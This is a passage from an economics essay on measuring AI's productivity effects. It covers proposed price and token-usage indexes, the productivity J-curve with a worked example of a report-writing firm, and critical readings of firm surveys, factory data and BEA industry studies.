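Bontadini and colleagues find no official price index that captures the fall in the cost of AI. They propose one that follows the price of what the best models can do, whether the improvement comes from chips, software or data. The Brookings plan, by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, similarly suggests adjusting software prices for benchmark scores, reliability or user satisfaction. With such an index, statisticians could see that fine-tuning had made a company's AI model twice as useful while its recorded cost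 stayed flat. The index would also have the same problems with test scores that weakened the Federal Reserve economists' correction to software inflation.

Makridis and Brynjolfsson also propose an index of how much AI each industry and region uses, to serve until new national accounts are ready. AI companies already count tokens to bill customers. Under the plan, these companies would convert their counts to a common unit, remove anything that identifies a customer and report totals by industry. Firms wouldn't have to fill in any forms, and the figures could appear almost immediately.

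The index would show where people use AI, which is hard to learn from surveys that ask only whether a firm uses it. But it would measure the volume of tokens, and newer models write much longer answers to the same questions, so the index could rise steeply without anyone getting more done. It also wouldn't reveal organizational capital, because a firm that had carefully redesigned its work might use fewer tokens than one whose staff pasted every email into a chatbot.

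Over the longer term, Makridis and Brynjolfsson want the accounts to identify AI assets separately and to record the AI services that each industry buys. They also want survey questions about which tasks people do with AI, and a satellite account for unpaid work at home. Finally, they suggest counting what they call intangible liabilities. A firm that builds its work around AI may gain an asset but also expose itself to hackers, leak private information or face claims from people whose writing was used to train the model. If statisticians count the asset and ignore the liabilities, they will overstate what AI has contributed.

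Suppose the report firm's new way of working sends clients' confidential data through an AI service, with a 5% chance each year of a leak that would cost $10 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, almost a third of the $1.6 million the firm spends building the asset. Neither the firm's books nor GDP would show any loss until a leak happened.

Such risks are hard to estimate. Makridis and Brynjolfsson support their claim that the risks are real by citing research in which companies with many unfixed security weaknesses had share returns 0.33% a month lower than safer companies. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou treated higher returns as the sign of a risk, because investors who expect trouble pay less for the shares and earn more if it doesn't come. Low returns are more consistent with investors underestimating the danger and losing money when it materialized, and they don't give statisticians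 a price to put on a balance sheet.

Some of the proposed liabilities are also transfers. If an AI company earns $1 million by taking readers from authors whose books it trained on, the authors' loss already lowers their measured income. Subtracting that loss from AI's contribution to GDP would count it twice, although an account of who gained and lost from AI would need to include it.

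## How unrecorded investment first lowers and later raises measured productivity

The accounts distort the report firm's measured productivity twice because they don't count its redesign as an asset. While the staff build the new way of working, the firm seems to produce too little for its inputs, because the accounts leave the redesign out of its output. Later, when the redesign raises output, the firm seems to get more from the same inputs, because the accounts leave the redesign out of those too.

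In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named the pattern after the shape of the error, which falls below zero and then rises above it. They expect it to accompany general purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which spread through most industries but bring firms little benefit until they reorganize.

### Two missing terms

The derivation starts with what firms really produce:

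true output = recorded output + unrecorded investment

They produce it with labor, recorded capital and unrecorded capital. Let u be unrecorded investment divided by recorded output, and let h be the income that unrecorded capital earns, also divided by recorded output. Growth accounting then gives

output growth + u × growth of unrecorded investment = (1 + u) × true TFP growth + labour share × labour growth + capital share × capital growth + h × growth of unrecorded capital

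A statistician who sees only the recorded items takes output growth and subtracts the labour and capital terms. What remains is

measured TFP growth = (1 + u) × true TFP growth − u × growth of unrecorded investment + h × growth of unrecorded capital

The factor (1 + u) adjusts for scale, because true output is slightly larger than recorded output. The second term is growth in unrecorded output, which makes firms look less productive than they are. The third is growth in an unrecorded input, which has the opposite effect.

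Suppose u and h are both 5%. Early on, unrecorded investment grows by 20% a year and the stock of unrecorded capital by 10%. Leaving scale aside, measured TFP growth is too low by 0.05 × 20% − 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5 percentage points. Later, investment growth slows to 2% while the stock still grows by 8%, so measured TFP growth is 0.3 percentage points too high. Once both grow by 3% a year, the two errors cancel.

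### Case D over ten years

The free AI tool lets each worker at the report firm write 125 reports a year instead of 100. Suppose 20 of the 100 workers spend two years on the redesign and then go back to writing. The firm gives up 2,500 reports a year while they do this, and the table values the redesign, as an asset, at the number of reports given up. The asset loses 40% of its value each year, as Corrado, Hulten and Sichel assumed for organizational capital, and the firm earns a 10% return on it. To cover the lost value and the return, the asset must yield extra reports each year equal to half its value at the start of that year.

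| Year | Workers on the redesign | Reports written | Reports per worker | Error in measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 10,000 | 100 | none |
| 1 | 20 | 10,000 | 100 | −20% |
| 2 | 20 | 11,250 | 112.5 | −10% |
| 3 | 0 | 14,500 | 145 | +16% |
| 4 | 0 | 13,700 | 137 | +10% |
| 5 | 0 | 13,220 | 132 | +6% |
| 10 | 0 | 12,556 | 126 | less than +1% |

If the accounts counted the redesign as an output and then as an input, productivity would rise by 25% in the first year and stay there. Instead, measured productivity does not rise in the first year, jumps 29% in the third and falls in the fourth. An analyst would probably conclude that AI began to work in year 3 and then fell short of expectations.

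The firm is 3,750 reports short over the first two years and gets 5,000 extra reports afterwards. The difference is its return for waiting.

Steady investment has a much smaller effect on measured growth. If eight workers always worked on the redesign, output would start 8% below the 12,500 reports that the full staff could write. It would then rise and level off at 12,750, which is 2% above that number. From then on, the growth figures would be correct, even though the accounts still left out the asset.

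The dip can also appear when a firm pays outsiders to do the redesign. All 100 workers keep writing, but the consultants' bill counts as an intermediate input and reduces value added. In *Unveiling the J-curve*, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys used records of purchases between businesses and found a J-curve among Belgian firms. Firms often booked spending on intangibles as intermediate inputs, which overstated their inputs relative to their output.

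### From share prices to a correction

Nobody can observe u or h directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer them from share prices, using the kind of regression that Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang ran on computers. If a dollar of recorded software adds $3 to a company's market value, they call 3 the intangible multiplier and attribute the extra $2 to unrecorded assets and the cost of putting the software into use. The correction is then

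true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (multiplier − 1) × recorded investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

If the multiplier is 3, software investment is 2% of output, and that investment grows by 10% a year while capital grows by 4%, then measured growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 6%, or 0.24 percentage points.

In an earlier draft, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) estimate the multipliers for research and development using data on American listed companies from 1961 to 2017. The simplest regression gives 2.89. Adding organizational capital, estimated from companies' overheads, and allowing for lasting differences between companies lowers the multiplier to 1.85. The implied unrecorded investment per dollar of research therefore falls from $1.89 to $0.85.

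Companies have invested steadily in research for decades, so the last bracket of the formula is close to zero for research and, according to the draft, this uncertainty should cause little error in the growth figures.

The correction is larger for computers, a newer kind of investment. In the published version, adjusting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software raises the level of TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. Most of this comes from software. Hardware accounts for 3.2% in the paper, or 3.7% in Syverson's (2022) slides of the same title.

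The 15.9% gap in the level of productivity built up over many years, so it should not be added to any one year's growth. If it accumulated evenly from 1961, when the draft's data begin, it would come to about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Very little of the gap comes from AI.

In theory the gap should close, because past investment eventually raises measured output. According to Syverson's slides, the first half of the J-curve is over for hardware and might be for software. If so, official figures should now overstate true productivity growth for these technologies. If the gap never closed, that would suggest investors had overpaid, unless firms kept increasing their unrecorded investment.

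### Could AI explain the slowdown?

In the 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also calculate how much unrecorded AI investment would explain why American GDP growth fell from 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017. The difference of 0.55 percentage points was worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies' measurable AI investment was $26–39 billion in 2016, so explaining the difference would require $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment for each recorded dollar. They considered this plausible for 2017, because investors had valued a dollar of computers at up to $11.80. They thought AI spending in earlier years was too small to explain much of the slowdown.

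Even the 2017 calculation understates how much unrecorded investment the theory requires. In its formula, growth in unrecorded investment lowers measured growth, so a constant $107 billion a year would lower GDP growth only in the first year. To take 0.55 percentage points off growth in each of the eight years, unrecorded investment would have had to rise by roughly $107 billion every year, reaching about $860 billion by the end, more than 20 times the recorded AI investment.

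### A mostly American effect

*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed companies in five countries between 2006 and 2020. Correcting for software raised American TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points above the official figures, and correcting for software, research and organizational capital together raised it by up to 1.6 points. The corrections for France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom were much smaller.

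Bounfour and colleagues suggest that European and Japanese firms rely on software written in the United States and avoid costly reorganizations. Another possibility is that American share prices reflect more monopoly profit, which would raise the multiplier even without a hidden asset. They mention that the European Union regulates the monopolistic behavior of companies such as Amazon and Google.

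The software data are also weak. Bounfour and colleagues had no software figures for individual companies, so they multiplied each company's total assets by software's share of assets in its industry. They added an estimate for subscriptions based on Japanese companies' overheads. Two companies in the same industry with the same assets and overheads therefore get the same software stock, even if one bought ten times as much software. The regression can show that investors prized large companies in software-heavy industries, but it is much less informative about whether software was the reason.

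The method is also hard to apply to AI because it multiplies recorded investment, and a firm that rents AI by the month records no AI asset.

### AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies manufacturers without using share prices. It links production records to plant managers' answers to questions about AI, collected with the US Census Bureau. One dataset covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, and the other follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and then to 2021. The technologies include machine vision, software that predicts equipment failure, and AI-controlled robots. Both surveys came before ChatGPT.

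About 23% of American plants used any AI in 2021. An index combines each plant's answers to measure how widely it used AI. The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more AI use, a typical difference between plants or firms.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants, 2021 | TFP | −1.3% |
| Firms compared with their own past, 2012–2017 | TFP | −1.9% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on expertise, 2021 | TFP | −44% |
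| Surviving firms, 2017–2021 | Growth in labour productivity | +0.3% |
| Surviving firms, 2017–2021 | Growth in employment | +0.8% |

The first estimate compares plants of similar size, industry, management and equipment. The second assumes that no firm used AI in 2012 and tests whether the performance of firms that had adopted it by 2017 fell relative to other firms. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its use of AI, which is evidence against the possibility that weak plants adopted AI because they were in trouble.

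The 44% loss needs careful interpretation. To find plants that used AI for reasons unrelated to their productivity, the economists compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. Plants without this barrier used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and their log value added was 0.064 lower than that of other plants of the same size. If AI use caused the whole gap, increasing it by one standard deviation would lower log value added by 0.064 ÷ 0.083 = 0.77, a 54% loss. Also accounting for each plant's capital reduces the estimated loss to 44%.

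Because the difference in AI use is so small, this calculation multiplies any other difference between the two groups by 12, and there may well be one. Only 12% of managers named a lack of expertise as a barrier, and a manager with no interest in AI has no reason to name it. Plants whose managers did name it may be more ambitious, and more productive for that reason.

McElheran and colleagues have some evidence against this. In workshops that make goods to order and in firms with a single plant, the answer about expertise predicted neither AI use nor productivity. If ambition were the explanation, the same links should have appeared there too. Even so, they apply the 44% only to the roughly 3% of plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise, and these were less digitized than average. The losses of 1–2% are a better guide to the typical manufacturer.

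### Who recovered

When firms are compared with their own past, the estimated effect of AI on productivity is positive for firms under about 13 years old and negative for older ones. For a firm aged 25, close to the average age, the estimated loss is about 2%.

Between 2017 and 2021, early adopters that stayed in business grew faster than other firms. McElheran and colleagues put the gain in labour productivity at roughly 2% for younger businesses, but in their regression that figure applies to a one-year-old firm. The estimated gain over the four years is 0.8% for a ten-year-old firm and zero for one aged about 46.

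The recovery was small for the average firm. A 0.3% gain in labour productivity over four years offsets less than a fifth of the earlier 1.9% loss in TFP, although the two measures differ. The comparison also leaves out adopters that closed, and McElheran and colleagues warn that the longer-run results could be less favourable than their estimates. The Census Bureau's version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence of J-curve-shaped returns", but the December 2025 abstract omits that phrase.

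The gains from AI may appear at plants other than the one that adopts it. Plants without AI were about 40% more productive when other plants in the same firm used it, though this estimate relies on the same question about expertise. A study of single plants could therefore overstate how much AI lowers the whole firm's productivity.

### A real loss or a measurement error?

In the theory, the dip is a measurement error, because the statistics don't count some of what the firm is investing in. But McElheran and colleagues think the factories' productivity losses were largely real. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people.

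Plants more than 25 years old also abandoned useful management practices. Their production workers became less likely to review performance figures or to know the plant's targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that losing these practices would lower TFP by about 32%, against a total loss of 68% at older plants, and conclude that it explains roughly half the loss. The true share is nearer a third, because losses compound. After a 32% loss, it takes a further 53% loss to reach 68%, so other causes account for the larger part.

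In the J-curve formula, a plant's scrapping of a useful routine counts as negative unrecorded investment. Complete accounts would show a bigger loss than the official ones, unless the plant was building something more valuable than the routine at the same time.

### Telling a J-curve from a failed investment

A delay may also mean that no gain is coming. The 2018 draft of *The Productivity J-Curve* acknowledges this rival explanation, which it associates with the economist Robert Gordon. The draft's historical examples can't rule out this explanation because they are technologies that succeeded, such as electricity, which factories took a generation to reorganize around. Few people remember the technologies that firms reorganized around without any gain.

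Suppose three firms have the same AI tool. One completes a successful redesign, another gives up on its redesign after two years, and the third never attempts one.

| Reports per worker | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign works | 100 | 112.5 | 145 | 137 |
| Redesign fails | 100 | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| No redesign | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |

The successful and failed redesigns produce identical records in the first year. Timesheets would show that 20 people worked on something, but not whether it was worth having. Even after the failed redesign, output rises by 25% when the 20 workers go back to writing, and a chart of productivity growth looks like a J-curve.

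A rebound in productivity is therefore weak evidence that reorganizing was worthwhile. A firm that reorganized has to become more productive than firms that use the same tool without reorganizing, and stay ahead long enough to make up for its earlier losses. The American manufacturers had not clearly done this by 2021. A fair test would also include firms that closed, because comparing only survivors leaves out reorganizations that bankrupted the firm.

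Earlier evidence could come from inside a firm. If the report firm redesigned one team at a time, in random order, it could compare the redesigned teams with those still waiting. The redesigned teams should write more or better reports within months, even while the firm's total output is still depressed.

Share prices could help measure unrecorded investment if researchers compared them with companies' later results. If a high market value in 2017 reflected better ways of working, the company should later have produced more or better output from its inputs. If it reflected monopoly power, profits would have come from higher prices instead. If it reflected optimism, neither the output gains nor the profits from higher prices would have followed. Revenue figures alone couldn't distinguish better ways of working from monopoly power.

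The theory also needs a time limit, because without one its defenders could always say that the payoff is still to come. The depreciation rate of organizational capital sets that limit. If this capital loses 40% of its value a year, a single burst of investment delivers more than 90% of its payoff within five years of completion. The theory could explain a firm that has seen no gain after ten years only if the firm's ways of working last much longer than economists usually assume, or it has kept increasing its investment.

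## What studies of AI-using firms and industries have found

Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* that American companies that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster than others but did not become clearly more productive. The researchers inferred each company's AI investment from the AI skills on its employees' résumés. According to *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a paper on how organizations use AI, the companies grew mainly by developing new products, and most of the growth occurred at larger ones.

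The companies may instead have become more efficient and cut their prices. The report firm did this, and its sales and workforce nearly doubled while its revenue per worker stayed the same. The evidence on new products makes this explanation less likely, but sales figures can't rule it out.

Studies of newer AI tools rely on executives' opinions, company accounts or industry price indexes, and each of these misses some gains.

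### What 734 finance executives reported

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives at American companies between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked the executives how AI had changed their companies' revenue, employment and output per worker over the past year, and what changes they expected from it over the next. Executives chose from ranges, and the economists counted an answer of "1 to 5%", for example, as 3%.

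AI's effect on revenue per worker is its effect on revenue minus its effect on employment. The average gain was 0.6% in 2025, though at least three-quarters of the companies had no gain. Companies that had invested in AI gained about one percentage point more than those that hadn't. Executives expected an average gain of 1.8% in 2026.

Revenue per worker rises if a company sells more at the same price with the same staff, or charges more for a better product. It doesn't capture gains that customers receive as lower prices or free improvements. The figure is also partly subjective, because the executive judges how much of the revenue growth in the company's accounts is due to AI.

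Baslandze and colleagues then split the gain into capital deepening and a remainder, much as the official productivity accounts do. Suppose AI raises a company's revenue by 2% and its capital by 1%, and lowers employment by 1%. Revenue per worker rises by 3% and capital per worker by 2%. With a capital share of 0.3, the extra capital accounts for 0.6 percentage points, and the other 2.4 points are growth in revenue-based TFP. In the survey, capital accounted for only about 15% of the average gain. A second method, based on what companies spent on AI hardware and in-house development, gave 16% for 2025 and 24% for 2026.

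Capital plays a small part because most companies rent AI. Small companies planned to put 65% of their 2026 AI spending into subscriptions, services and training, and large ones 54%. None of this counts as capital. Baslandze and colleagues also don't subtract it as an intermediate input, because they start from revenue instead of value added. The omission matters little so far, because the average respondent expected to spend $8.3 million on AI in 2026, or about 0.24% of average revenue. Subtracting that amount would leave most of the expected 1.8%.

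### New products and new customers

To find out where the gains came from, Baslandze and colleagues compared companies by their reasons for investing in AI. In 2025, revenue per worker grew 0.8 percentage points more at companies that considered product development an important reason than at other AI investors. The difference was the same for companies that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Companies that wanted to cut costs showed no clear gain.

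These results depend on how the companies are weighted. The link with product development disappeared for 2025 when the economists weighted the sample to match the mix of American firms. When they also gave more weight to companies with more employees, product development mattered more and reaching customers no longer had a clear effect. Larger companies that wanted to reduce labor costs also expected bigger gains in 2026.

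AI could be cutting costs despite the weak link between cost-cutting and revenue per worker, because that measure reflects higher sales better than it reflects savings. If the report firm used AI to save half of the $2 million it spends on data, electricity and proofreading, its profit would rise by $1 million but its revenue per worker would stay at $100,000. If it passed the saving on to customers, revenue per worker could fall.

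Some of the sales that AI-using firms gain may come from competitors. A company that uses AI to write better advertisements can win customers from a rival that makes an equally good product. Its revenue per worker rises, at least until it hires, and the rival's falls until it cuts staff. The industry produces no more than before, so economists can't estimate AI's effect on the economy by adding up such gains.

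### Why executives see a bigger gain than revenue shows

Executives also estimated AI's effect on output per worker directly, and these estimates were much higher than the revenue figures. The table uses averages from the paper's *Internet Appendix* (2026).

| Effect of AI | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives see it | +1.8% | +3.0% |
| Revenue per worker, calculated from their answers | +0.6% | +1.8% |
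| Gap, in percentage points | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delays and unpriced quality. Staff may already work faster while they are still experimenting with AI, so the revenue comes later. They note that the gain executives perceived in 2025 matches the revenue gain those executives expected for 2026. But the executives gave both answers in the same survey, so the match shows only that they expect revenue to catch up. A later survey showing that it had would be stronger evidence.

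Delay also explains the gap better for some businesses than for others. A drug company may wait years to sell what its researchers discover, but a market research firm usually sells a report within weeks of writing it. A lasting gap at the research firm would therefore mean that nobody bought the extra reports, or that the time saved went into something other than reports. In the second case, the firm's potential output would have risen without any increase in its actual output.

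Unpriced quality improvements, as in case C, are plausible because executives also said AI had improved customer satisfaction. The customer support trials found some such improvements, mostly small.

Lower prices would produce the same gap. If companies charged 1.2% less than they would have without AI, output per worker could rise by 1.8% while revenue per worker rose by only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues' survey did not ask how AI had affected prices, but they may have other data that could test this explanation. Most respondents belong to a panel that regularly reports how much its companies' prices have risen. The economists used those reports only to check how well executives forecast, but they could also compare price growth at companies that invested in AI with price growth at similar companies that didn't.

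The executives may instead be too optimistic. The percentage gain they expect in revenue per worker in 2026 is more than seven times the share of revenue that companies planned to spend on AI. That gain could be real if companies were also putting a lot of unrecorded effort into reorganizing, as the J-curve theory suggests, but the estimates could equally be too high. Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge that optimism may influence the answers. They show that the panel's past forecasts of sales, prices and wages were accurate on average, but executives could check those forecasts against their companies' books. They can't check their estimates of AI's effect the same way, because the books don't show what sales would have been without AI.

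*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 BEA paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares what businesses expected from AI with what happened. By late 2025, businesses' forecasts of their AI use were accurate. Just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and about 21% later were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries, according to TechInformed.

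The answer ranges may also exaggerate the gap. Suppose an executive thinks AI raised output per worker by 1.2% and revenue per worker by 0.8%. The first answer falls in the "1 to 5%" range and counts as 3%, while the second rounds to "little to no change" and counts as zero, so a true gap of 0.4 percentage points becomes 3 points. Baslandze and colleagues still found a gap when they used the bottom or top of each range, but they always counted "little to no change" as zero.

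The survey can't separate these explanations. The gap is therefore weak evidence of a hidden gain in output that will later appear in revenue.

### Most firms report no effect yet

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but over 80% said it had changed neither productivity nor employment in the past three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

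The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with output up by 0.8% and employment down by 0.7%. About half of the gain would come from producing with fewer people. Baslandze and colleagues' respondents expected AI to raise output per worker by 3.0% in a single year. The two surveys took place at almost the same time, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta helped run both. Yotzov and colleagues' research teams collected their answers between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The surveys differed in countries, samples and wording, and these differences alone changed the answer by more than the whole gain that Yotzov and colleagues' executives expected.

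The reported share of firms that use AI depends on how the survey question is worded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses Census Bureau data from the same three months and finds that 18% of American firms used AI, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Goldschlag explains in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the bureau had just broadened its question from whether firms used AI to produce goods and services to whether they used it in any business function. The change raised the reported share from 10% to 17%. A firm that uses AI only in marketing could therefore count as an adopter in one study but not in another.

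Goldschlag also expects executives' estimates to become less reliable over time. A firm that has used AI for a month can compare its work before and after adopting it. After five years, the firm will also have changed its staff, software and products, so its executives will find it hard to judge how much of the result came from AI.

### What company accounts show

Studies based on company accounts don't depend on executives' guesses about AI's effect, but the accounts record money instead of quantities. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) links a Bank of Italy survey to the balance sheets of Italian firms with at least 50 employees. In late 2024, about 11% of these firms used AI. Labour productivity and profits improved more at firms that adopted AI than at firms that didn't. Adopters also employed more white-collar and fewer blue-collar workers,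 with no clear change in their total workforce.

The survey question gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI. Some firms counted as AI adopters may therefore have only bought a robot or moved their files to an online server. The shift away from blue-collar jobs would be less surprising if many had bought robots. Ropele and Tagliabracci also caution that the survey doesn't measure how intensively a firm used AI.

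In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI raised labour productivity at European firms by about 4%, mainly at larger firms, because workers had more capital to work with. If capital's share of income is 0.3 and more capital is the only cause, a 4% gain requires about 13% more capital per worker. In that case, total factor productivity (TFP) would show no gain, because it excludes the contribution of added capital.

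This seems to conflict with the American survey, in which capital accounted for only about 15% of the gain. Timing may explain the difference. The European data run from 2019 to 2024, so they include years when using AI often meant buying equipment and building software. By 2025, a company could subscribe to a chatbot without doing either.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no clear link between AI and revenue per employee among America's largest listed companies from 2016 to 2025. However, companies in the early stages of adopting AI were 1–3% less profitable than those without it, while companies that used it throughout the business were about 6% more profitable. AI could raise profit in this way if it mainly reduced what companies spend on suppliers, since such savings don't change revenue per employee. But technology companies accounted for two-thirds of advanced adoption in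 2025, and they may have been more profitable for other reasons. Comparing companies at different stages also doesn't show that any one company's profits fell and then recovered, as a J-curve requires.

Using Danish records, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had little effect on workers' earnings or hours, as Agyekum (2026) explains in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* The chatbots could still have affected output. If each writer at the report firm produced 25% more reports in the same hours for the same pay, records of pay and hours would not show the increase.

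Agyekum has designed a study that would link Canadian firms' accounts to a measure of how much of their employees' work AI could do, but has so far tested the method only on artificial data. The study would cover far more firms than an executive survey. However, it would deflate each firm's value added by an industry price index and compare firms within the same industry, and this combination can show no effect when adopters cut their prices.

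### Do adopters charge less?

Price data would help to settle these questions, but few if any studies compare what AI adopters and other firms actually charged. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where adopters expected smaller increases in their own prices than non-adopters did. If their prices did rise by less, Italian accounts would understate how much more adopters produced, because part of the gain would have gone to customers.

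Those expectations could have another cause. The adopters also expected lower inflation across the economy in the medium to long term, and a firm that expects its suppliers and rivals to raise prices slowly will usually plan to do the same. A stronger test would use the data that the Bank of Italy's survey collects on past price changes to compare each firm's changes before and after it adopted AI.

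Even actual prices can mislead when a firm sells several services. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) analyzes competition between an expensive law firm and a cheaper one. Some of the expensive firm's work is open to AI, and the rest is restricted. Suppose the firm bills 1,000 hours of restricted work at $1,000 an hour and 1,000 hours of other work at $600, for an average of $800. If a cheaper rival with AI takes half of the other work, the expensive firm's average rises to $867. The firm appears to have raised its prices by 8%, although neither rate has changed.

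Ropele and Tagliabracci cite research by Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that firms using AI to set prices grew faster in sales, employment and market value. If the software finds customers who will pay more, a firm's revenue productivity rises even if it produces no more from the same inputs. A study that treats all AI use alike would count this as a productivity gain.

### Prices in AI-intensive industries

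Industry accounts avoid part of the problem because they record a price cut as higher real output, but they can still miss better quality and reorganization. BEA economists Highfill and Samuels used these accounts in two papers. They divided 19 sectors into quarters by the share of firms using AI in 2022. The top quarter contained information, professional services, real estate and leasing, company management, and education, which together include 11 of the 61 industries in the data.

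The economists compared growth in 2022 and 2023 with growth from 1998 to 2021, both in AI-intensive industries and in other industries. The estimate in the last column shows how much more the growth rate changed in the AI-intensive industries than in the others. All figures are percentages or percentage points a year.

| | AI-intensive, before 2022 | AI-intensive, 2022–2023 | Others, before 2022 | Others, 2022–2023 | Estimate |
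|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output price | 1.20 | 2.28 | 2.22 | 5.58 | −2.28 |
| TFP | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 | +2.15 |
| Labour productivity | 2.91 | 2.99 | 1.24 | 0.02 | +1.30 |

Highfill and Samuels conclude that AI intensity was associated with lower prices, but prices in AI-intensive industries grew faster than they had before 2022. The estimate is negative because price growth in the other industries accelerated three times as much. Those industries include farming, mining, construction and restaurants, and inflation was unusually high in 2022 and 2023 as the costs of energy, food and materials surged. An industry that mostly sells professional advice would have been less exposed to that surge even without AI.

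The labour productivity estimate has the same weakness. Growth in the AI-intensive industries barely changed, from 2.91% to 2.99% a year. Nearly all of the estimated 1.30-point gain arose because labour productivity stopped growing in the other industries. TFP growth sped up in the AI-intensive industries, but about two-fifths of the TFP estimate came from a decline in the other industries.

Highfill and Samuels's method assumes that outside events would have changed growth by the same amount in both groups. Running the same comparison on an earlier period of high energy and food prices would help test this assumption. If prices in the same 11 industries also grew relatively slowly during that period, AI would be an unlikely explanation for their relatively slow price growth in 2022.

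### One result measured twice

The papers on prices and TFP are not separate pieces of evidence, since they mostly report the same result. TFP growth equals input price growth minus output price growth, so a TFP estimate can be calculated from the price paper's output price estimate and input contributions. The table shows this calculation for both of the authors' definitions of an AI-intensive industry, in percentage points a year.

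| Contribution to the difference in output price growth | Defined by AI use in 2022 | Defined by AI use in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | −1.13 | −1.52 |
| Materials | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Capital | +0.98 | +0.50 |
| Energy and services | +0.18 | −0.27 |
| Remainder, due to higher TFP growth | −2.12 | −0.87 |
| Output price | −2.28 | −2.41 |

The remainders almost exactly match Highfill and Samuels's estimates in the companion paper that TFP grew by 2.15 points more under the first definition and 0.91 points more under the second. The second estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

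The table also shows why the price result holds under both definitions while the TFP result doesn't. With the 2022 definition, higher contributions from capital and services almost fully offset lower ones from labor and materials, so TFP accounts for nearly all the difference in output prices. The 2018 definition replaces education with finance in the AI-intensive group. Input prices then account for almost two-thirds of the difference, and TFP for much less than under the 2022 definition.

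Highfill and Samuels suggest that AI may have reduced demand for workers and so held down their pay. But most of the difference in labor's contribution to prices between AI-intensive and other industries comes from workers without a college degree. In the other industries, their pay added 1.23 percentage points a year to output prices in 2022 and 2023, up from 0.51 before. In AI-intensive industries, it added 0.23 points, up from 0.22. Wages rose quickly in restaurants and warehouses after the pandemic, which would produce the same difference even if AI had no effect.

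The higher contribution from capital could mean that AI-intensive industries kept some of their gains as profit, since a higher margin appears in the accounts as a higher price of capital. The estimate of that contribution is too imprecise to show whether they did.

### Could 5% of firms have done this?

In the surveys that Highfill and Samuels used, 5.2% of firms reported using AI in 2022 and 4.4% in 2023, including firms that had only tested it. A sector could rank in the top quarter for AI use if a little over 7% of its firms used it. In 2022, nearly a quarter of all firms didn't know whether they used AI.

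With so few firms using AI, those firms would need very large gains to move a whole industry's prices. Suppose 10% of an industry's firms use AI and, because they are larger than average, make 30% of its sales. To lower the industry's price growth by 2.3 points without other firms' help, they would have to lower their own price growth by 2.3 ÷ 0.30, or almost 8 points a year. If they made only 10% of sales, they would have to lower it by 23 points. The required reduction would be smaller if competition forced other firms to match it, but those firms could not do so for long without lowering their own costs. ChatGPT was also released only in November 2022, after most of the first of the two years had passed.

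The AI-intensive group includes companies that make AI as well as those that use it. If software companies became more productive at writing software, the estimate would count this as a benefit of using AI. Highfill and Samuels say that current data don't allow them to separate the makers from the users. They describe their results as exploratory and don't claim that AI caused the differences.

The *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account* (BEA, 2026) now extends to 2024, so economists can add a year with lower inflation and more AI use. The earlier differences should grow as more firms adopt AI if AI caused them, but shrink or reverse if the inflation surge did.

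Comparing industries also can't reveal an effect that AI has on all of them. Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American inflation between 2007 and 2025, and more in recent years. Abo-Zaid measures AI by national patents, capital, investment and data-center activity. Both results could be right, because building data centers can raise the price of chips and electricity for everyone while firms that use AI raise their prices more slowly than firms that don't.

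### Later evidence from states and industries

*AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a later BEA paper by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, compares the same industry in different states, such as professional services in Texas and in Ohio, by how often workers told Gallup pollsters they used AI. Real output had grown faster since 2020 where workers used AI more. This comparison removes the effect of price shocks that hit an industry nationwide, which were the main problem with the earlier papers.

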